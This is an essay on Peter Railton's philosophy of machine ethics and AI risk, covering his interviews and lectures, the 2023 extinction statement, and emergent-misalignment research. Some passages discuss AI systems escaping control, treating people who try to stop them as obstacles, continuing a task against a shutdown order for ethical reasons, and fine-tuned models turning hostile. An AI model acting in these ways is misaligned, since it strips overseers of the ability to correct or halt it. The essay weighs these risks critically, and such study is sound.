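In the Future of Life Institute interview of August 2020, Lucas Perry began by asking Railton whether metaethics matters for alignment. Railton thinks it does, because many people suspect that values are entirely subjective, and if they are, creating ethical AI is "not a very well defined problem". Since humanity has no single value system to give a machine, he would rather aim for a machine that can learn the most justified one. That requires some idea of what would justify or correct a moral claim.

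Railton thinks sceptics set the standard for objective morality too high by supposing it would need something like God's commands, only without God. But even a supremely powerful and knowledgeable being could give immoral commands, so its existence wouldn't settle what is right. Likewise, a superintelligence's power and knowledge would not by themselves make its moral verdicts correct.

People have ordinary practices of moral criticism that help them solve problems and correct their opinions. Railton points out that a pragmatist such as John Dewey, or a follower of Kant, could agree with this without accepting his naturalism. That makes his proposal easier to accept but also reduces the role of metaethics. He holds that engineers need only reject scepticism and can leave the remaining disputes to philosophers.

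Railton advises relying on what the leading moral theories agree on. This is also a sensible safety precaution, because a machine built on a single theory would carry that theory's mistakes into every decision. But the theories agree least in hard cases, where people most want guidance.

One hard case is Railton's example of the patient who wants her care machine to hide a worrying vital sign from the doctor. She may value her privacy, or fear that the doctor will prescribe something she won't like. A machine that simply adopts her preferences won't report the sign, but one that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or to let them come to harm, presumably will. In the first of his 2022 lectures, Railton argues that no robot could obey that law. Traffic is dangerous, so the robot couldn't let its owner drive anywhere, but confining her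 to the house would harm her too.

Railton's own machine would have to judge whether secrecy was in her interest, which on his 1986 account depends on what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant. If she fears a drug that no doctor would prescribe for her, the machine could tell her so. If she understands the danger and still says no, a utilitarian might report the reading to protect her health, while a Kantian might think the decision is hers. Railton doesn't say who is right, though he thinks the machine could learn from its mistakes. The cautious course would be to explain the risk, urge her to call the doctor, and refuse to falsify the record. This would leave the decision to her, unlike going to the doctor without her knowledge.

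### Willing servants

Perry objected that, although a machine that can disagree with people might enlighten them when it is right, one that had learned morality badly could act on its mistakes. The result could be a catastrophe if developers moved too quickly. He asked how Railton would balance the potential benefit against the risk.

"Wish I had an answer," Railton replied. He then turned to the opposite danger, that machines without moral independence would be "very willing servants" of people with malicious intentions. He argued that nobody can keep AI away from such people, because it has already spread and inequalities of wealth and power guarantee that it will spread further. The only defence he could see was to ally with intelligent systems that could act as a counterforce. That contest would soon go far beyond human understanding, so the allied machines would need a moral core that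 kept working as they became more intelligent.

This meets part of the objection. Obedience isn't as safe as Perry's question makes it sound, because the person giving the orders may be malicious. But Railton only shows that both designs carry risks, and gives no reason to think that an independent machine with bad morals is less dangerous than an obedient one controlled by a malicious person. He also suggests that it would be enough if machines were at least as likely as we are to get things right. That standard is too low, because a program running in a hundred thousand homes could make the same mistake in all of them, while a nurse who misjudges a patient's wishes wrongs one patient.

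The argument also fails to distinguish people who use machines from people who build them. If someone tells a well-made machine to do harm, its capacity to refuse may stop him. But someone who can train his own machine will leave that capacity out, and then Railton needs the counterforce. A moral error would do the most harm in that case because, by his own account, humans couldn't follow what their machine allies were doing. His best answer to Perry is the more modest machine of the 2020 chapter, which is unsure of its goals and stops to ask. It would frustrate many malicious users, and no one would have to trust it to fight on their behalf.

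Earlier in the interview, Perry describes the "long reflection", which he attributes to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, among others. Under this proposal, humanity would first bring existential risk close to zero, then take its time to work out what is valuable, and only afterwards shape the future. Railton doesn't object to the idea as he understands it, but he questions who "we" are. He wants artificial systems to take part, with interests of their own, because he is sure that some of his moral beliefs are mistaken and hopes AI might help correct them. He admits that he can't think of a way to guarantee against existential risk from AI, or even from human intelligence, which he says may be the bigger problem. He suspects that the best way to face such risks is as "communities of inquirers".

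The long reflection is attractive because it would begin only after humanity was secure. Railton would change that order by bringing machines into the discussion while people were still unsure whether the machines were safe. Machines that had learned morality badly would then be helping to judge their own moral learning.

### The Uehiro Lectures

Railton gave the Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics at Oxford, titled "Ethics and Artificial Intelligence", on three Mondays in May 2022. In his abstract on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2022 Lectures* page, he mentions the possibility of artificial agents that exceed human comprehension or control. But he says that, regardless of whether or when that threat becomes realistic, partially intelligent systems are already making decisions with some independence and a real risk of harm. He asks how these systems could become sensitive to moral considerations.

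The first lecture, on 9 May, was about moral learning. Railton began by listing problems that AI raises, including manipulation, lost jobs, biased decisions, growing inequality and the control of superintelligence, which he connected with existential risk. The last problem on his list was what he called the "not so super" machine intelligence problem, in which people give systems tasks and degrees of independence that the systems aren't yet fit for, through stupidity and error as well as for money. He said he would concentrate on this problem because it might be critical in dealing with all the others.

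As Maximilian Kiener reports in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, superintelligence was not Railton's primary concern. But it was among his concerns, and he thought that work on present systems might help with it. He asked only that these systems have the sensitivity to ethical concerns he had described in 2020, not full moral understanding. He argued again that better rules wouldn't be enough, just as owning a good Finnish grammar wouldn't enable him to speak Finnish.

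In the second lecture, on 16 May, Railton (2022) turned to artificial agency, after warning his audience that they were entering an "expertise free zone". He proposed thinking of artificial agents as allies, which needn't be persons or full moral agents. He said that parents eventually realise a child with no independence isn't trustworthy, because she will pick up whatever is around her, and he thinks the same is true of machines. He therefore called the promise of independent machines "inextricable" from their threat.

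He also told the audience that it was too late to choose whether to allow dangerous systems that might escape human control, since some already existed and were beginning to escape it. He thought the most serious threats for now came from people who misused machines or didn't understand them, though he expected the machines themselves to cause more of the trouble over time. He considered centralised human control unlikely and probably undesirable, so he looked for defences spread among many agents, some of them artificial. But the difficulty of controlling some systems doesn't show that engineers should give later ones more independence, and it might equally be a reason to give them less.

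Railton described research on games and vision to show that machines can respond to features nobody has programmed into them. Programs that learned chess by playing against themselves, with only whether they had won as feedback, rediscovered familiar strategies and found new ones. Neural networks trained on large numbers of images came to detect edges, then intersections of edges, then more complex features, much as the human visual system does. Railton inferred that this way of seeing isn't unique to the human brain. If moral features were similar, very different learners might come to recognise the same ones.

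Kiener warns that an image program that correctly recognises a photograph of Railton might mistake him for Mount Everest after someone changes a few pixels in a way no human would notice. So a machine can process images much as people do and still make mistakes that no person would make. A machine that had recognised harm and consent in every test might fail in a similar way, and a malicious user would have good reason to look for such failures. This makes Perry's objection harder to answer, because people might not discover that a machine had learned morality badly until it acted.

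The series ended on 23 May. Railton ends his abstract by asking how far moral learning by machines might go, and how people might foster the machines' moral development "and perhaps ours as well". According to Kiener's account of the lectures as a whole, Railton suggested a new social contract to regulate the community of humans and AI. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher in the audience, was among those who objected that satisfying an interest increases someone's well-being, but AI systems have no well-being. Railton conceded that artificial interests differ from human ones, but insisted that machines have genuine interests insofar as events advance their objectives.

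That concession doesn't weaken Railton's argument about safety, because a machine can keep an agreement without feeling anything. Whether it does depends on its objectives and on what happens if it breaks the agreement. Kiener's point about accountability is more damaging. The parties to a contract normally hold one another to account, and Railton agrees that AI systems aren't yet accountable in any morally relevant sense. If nobody can enforce a contract against a far more powerful machine, the contract protects people only while the machine has its own reasons to keep it.

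### Safety against a dictator

Railton took the subject to a wider audience that summer. The podcast Philosophy Bites released *Peter Railton on AI and Ethics* (2022) on 1 July. On 4 August the Uehiro Centre published *How to understand and interact with AI* (2022), an interview with the Oxford philosopher Katrien Devolder.

When Devolder asks about very powerful machines and the chance that a single bad one might destroy the world, Railton says this could happen completely by accident. His example is GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which learned something about programming because its training texts included computer code. Nothing serious came of this, he says, but a system might learn by accident to write code that altered its own dispositions, and then behave in ways its designers never intended.

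Railton compares the remedy to a people's protection against dictators, which comes from a population that notices when someone is gathering too much power and can organise to stop them. Regulations don't provide this protection, because the government enforces them. He thinks other machines would help resist a dominant AI, since it would prevent them from achieving their own goals, and they might anticipate its behaviour better than humans could. He admits that he worries about this and that "you can't programme a guarantee".

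The proposal depends on the other machines having goals that a dominant system would frustrate. Copies of that system, or machines whose goals it offered to satisfy, might have no reason to resist it. Machines able to organise against a dominant AI could also organise against people. Railton thinks that people have to earn the machines' cooperation, and gives the example of a driver who uses false signals to squeeze past self-driving cars at an intersection. If enough drivers did this, the cars would learn to block them, and everyone would get through more slowly.

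Good behaviour by humans would not be enough, however. In another of Railton's examples, automated fishing boats that valued only their own catch would overfish, as human crews do. If each boat also gave some weight to the others' goals, they could learn to fish sustainably. Because the ability to learn would not be enough without this concern for others, the boats' builders would have to get that concern right before the boats could form the kind of community Railton has in mind.

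## The extinction statement and after, 2023–2026

Less than ten months after his interview with Devolder, Railton signed a public warning about AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from the technology, released it on 30 May 2023. The full warning reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

### The signature

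Railton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did the philosophers David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer. The statement lists him as "Professor of Philosophy at University of Michigan, Ann Arbor". A copy of the center's page from 31 May, the day after the release, already includes his name.

Railton's signature is almost certainly genuine. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatories through email confirmation or personal contact. People who signed on the website had to give a work email address, and the Center sent them a verification message. His name was still on the list in a copy from 2024 or later, so he had time to object if someone had added it by mistake.

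We can infer little about why Railton signed from who else did, because the signatories disagree about so much. Greene signed, although he and Railton have opposing views of moral intuition. So did Russell, Petersen, Ord and MacAskill, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were building the most advanced AI systems.

### What he agreed to

Anyone who signs the statement accepts that AI poses some risk of human extinction, that people can reduce this risk, and that reducing it deserves worldwide attention, in the same class as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The word "alongside" doesn't imply a ranking of the three dangers.

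The sentence gives no probability of extinction, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could sign it, and so could someone who thinks it is one in two. People can reasonably make preventing extinction a priority even if they think it unlikely, as they can with nuclear war. The sentence also gives no date, so a signatory may expect the danger in five years or in fifty.

The statement also does not specify a cause. Extinction might come from a machine that escapes human control, from people who use an obedient machine as a weapon, or from an accident. Railton had discussed all three kinds of danger by 2022, so he could sign without choosing between them. The statement contains no policy either, so a signatory might want a treaty, a licensing system, more safety research or, as Railton did, machines that can learn ethics.

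The press release went further than the one-sentence statement. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for as much effort as the world had devoted to nuclear risks. Railton didn't sign the press release, though he may agree with both points.

Railton doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he signed. He may have been alarmed by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its more capable model GPT-4, released in March 2023, but that is a guess. The Center wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show how many experts took them seriously. Railton had been discussing such risks in interviews and lectures for several years, and could have signed just to support those aims.

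Signing the statement was also consistent with Railton's decision, in the Uehiro Lectures, to concentrate on machines that are far from superintelligent. A cancer researcher can believe that preventing nuclear war is a global priority and still study cancer. Railton's work was more closely connected to the larger danger than the cancer researcher's is, since he hoped that solving the nearer problem would help with the more distant one.

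### Objections to the statement

Critics replied at once. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it, not the technology itself. They described those behind the statement as a powerful group of AI technologists. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported over 350 initial signatories and listed harms that critics considered more immediate, including exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes.

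Railton could accept much of this. In 2022 he too thought people were the greater danger for the time being, and he was neither a technologist nor the head of an AI company. But he also expected more trouble from the machines themselves later. If he was right, a society that dealt only with the people in control would be unprepared for that trouble.

The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is harder to assess. Attention is limited, and a government that spends its time on superintelligence may neglect biased hiring software. Hendrycks answers that people should deal with immediate and future risks together, which is harder to do than to say. The objection applies less to Railton's research than to the statement he signed, because a machine that could recognise unfair treatment would be useful in hiring even if no one ever built a superintelligence.

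### Two more demanding letters

It is unclear whether Railton signed either of the two best-known letters from the Future of Life Institute, which had interviewed him in 2020. The letters' demands are much more specific than the Center's sentence, so we can't infer his view of them from his support for that sentence.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead.

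Railton's published views give reasons both to support and to oppose a ban on superintelligence. The fear that superintelligence could escape control is a good reason to support one, and a pause would give researchers time to find out how machines might learn ethics. But he thought central control over AI was unlikely to work and probably undesirable, and a ban would need a great deal of it. He might also have disliked the word "loyal" in the 2023 letter, whose signatories wanted developers to make their systems "trustworthy, and loyal", because he thinks a machine that is merely loyal is dangerous when its owner is dangerous.

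### "Living with Artificial Agents"

Railton retired on 31 May 2025 after spending his whole career at Michigan, where he had taught since 1979. According to Michigan Philosophy News' *The Grue* (2025), he and his colleague Sarah Buss are due to give the university's Tanner Lectures, a series on human values, in 2027–2028.

On 13 March 2026 Railton gave the David Norton Memorial Lecture, a public lecture at the University of Delaware (2026). In the abstract of *Living with Artificial Agents*, Railton (2026) starts from the limitations of large language models that have learned only from language. He writes that developers are trying to overcome these limitations by giving AI systems agency. He defines agency as "internally-guided" behaviour, meaning that a system perceives its surroundings for itself and uses what it perceives to select actions in light of its own goals. This definition requires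 neither consciousness nor moral responsibility, so a warehouse robot could meet it.

The abstract doesn't explain what is wrong with learning from language alone, but Railton's account of how infants learn suggests an answer. A model that learns only from text can learn whether it predicted the next word correctly, but not whether the advice in the text would have worked. An agent that tries to get a car out of a crowded parking lot learns something from the other drivers that it could not learn from a description of them.

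Railton says that agency could improve the performance of artificial systems, but at the risk that they escape human control. Both the promise and the risk come from a system's ability to notice obstacles and find its own way around them. A system with this ability needs less supervision, but it may treat a person who tries to stop it as an obstacle.

His remedy is self-regulation. He argues that an agent's internal guidance must include some response to safety and ethical concerns, as it must in humans if they are to behave morally. He notes that psychologists who study how children become morally independent increasingly emphasise learning from experience over innate principles. Since learning is the great strength of artificial agents, he asks whether they could become sensitive to these concerns in a similar way. The abstract contains no training method.

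The proposal improves on the 2020 chapter's idea of machines that learn by watching people, because an agent can make a mistake, see someone's reaction and adjust. Becoming agents makes machines more dangerous, but it also gives them the kind of experience that moral learning seems to need.

But the agent has to receive the right feedback. If its developers reward it only for finishing tasks, it will learn from failing to finish them but not from injuring a bystander. Children also make most of their moral mistakes while they are small, weak and under supervision, whereas an artificial agent might have access to a bank account or a hospital's records from its first day at work. Developers could let it practise in a simulation first, but they would need to know that it would behave the same way outside.

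Railton also treats safety and ethics as though an agent could learn them as one subject, but they can conflict. Suppose an agent is delivering medicine when its operators order it to shut down, and it has good evidence that a patient will die if it stops. An ethical person in its place might carry on. Safety may require the agent to stop, because people can't yet tell an agent that has good evidence from one that only thinks it does. An agent that regulated itself would need to know which concern takes priority, and different agents might learn different answers from experience alone.

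### Evidence from newer AI systems

Railton's claims about machines were largely speculative when he wrote his chapter. Researchers have since published findings that bear on those claims, though none of them designed their work to test them.

Language models have become much better at answering moral questions. In the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls that early systems did so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless until developers trained models to follow instructions. But models may be imitating good answers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish producing morally appropriate answers from producing them because of the considerations that matter morally, and call for tests to tell them apart. Railton's definition of sensitivity similarly requires a model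 to detect what matters. A model's verdict on Switch or Footbridge would be weak evidence that it does, because philosophers have published verdicts on such cases for decades. Testers would learn more by changing the details of unfamiliar cases to see whether the model responds to the changes that matter and ignores the rest.

Research on emergent misalignment bears on Railton's claim that ethics could be hard to separate from general intelligence. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure computer code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer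 security class. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as its code, much as Railton thinks observers do when they judge what sort of person would push a man off a bridge.

This supports the idea that a model's ethical dispositions are connected, so that damage to one can spread to others, but it doesn't show that they are connected to its intelligence. Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, yet 99% were coherent. Coherence is a weak test of intelligence, but if the models' intelligence depended on their ethics, fewer of their answers should have been coherent. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few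 hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse the damage. That is encouraging for developers, but it also suggests that good conduct in these systems is easy to change in either direction, which is the opposite of what Railton hoped for.
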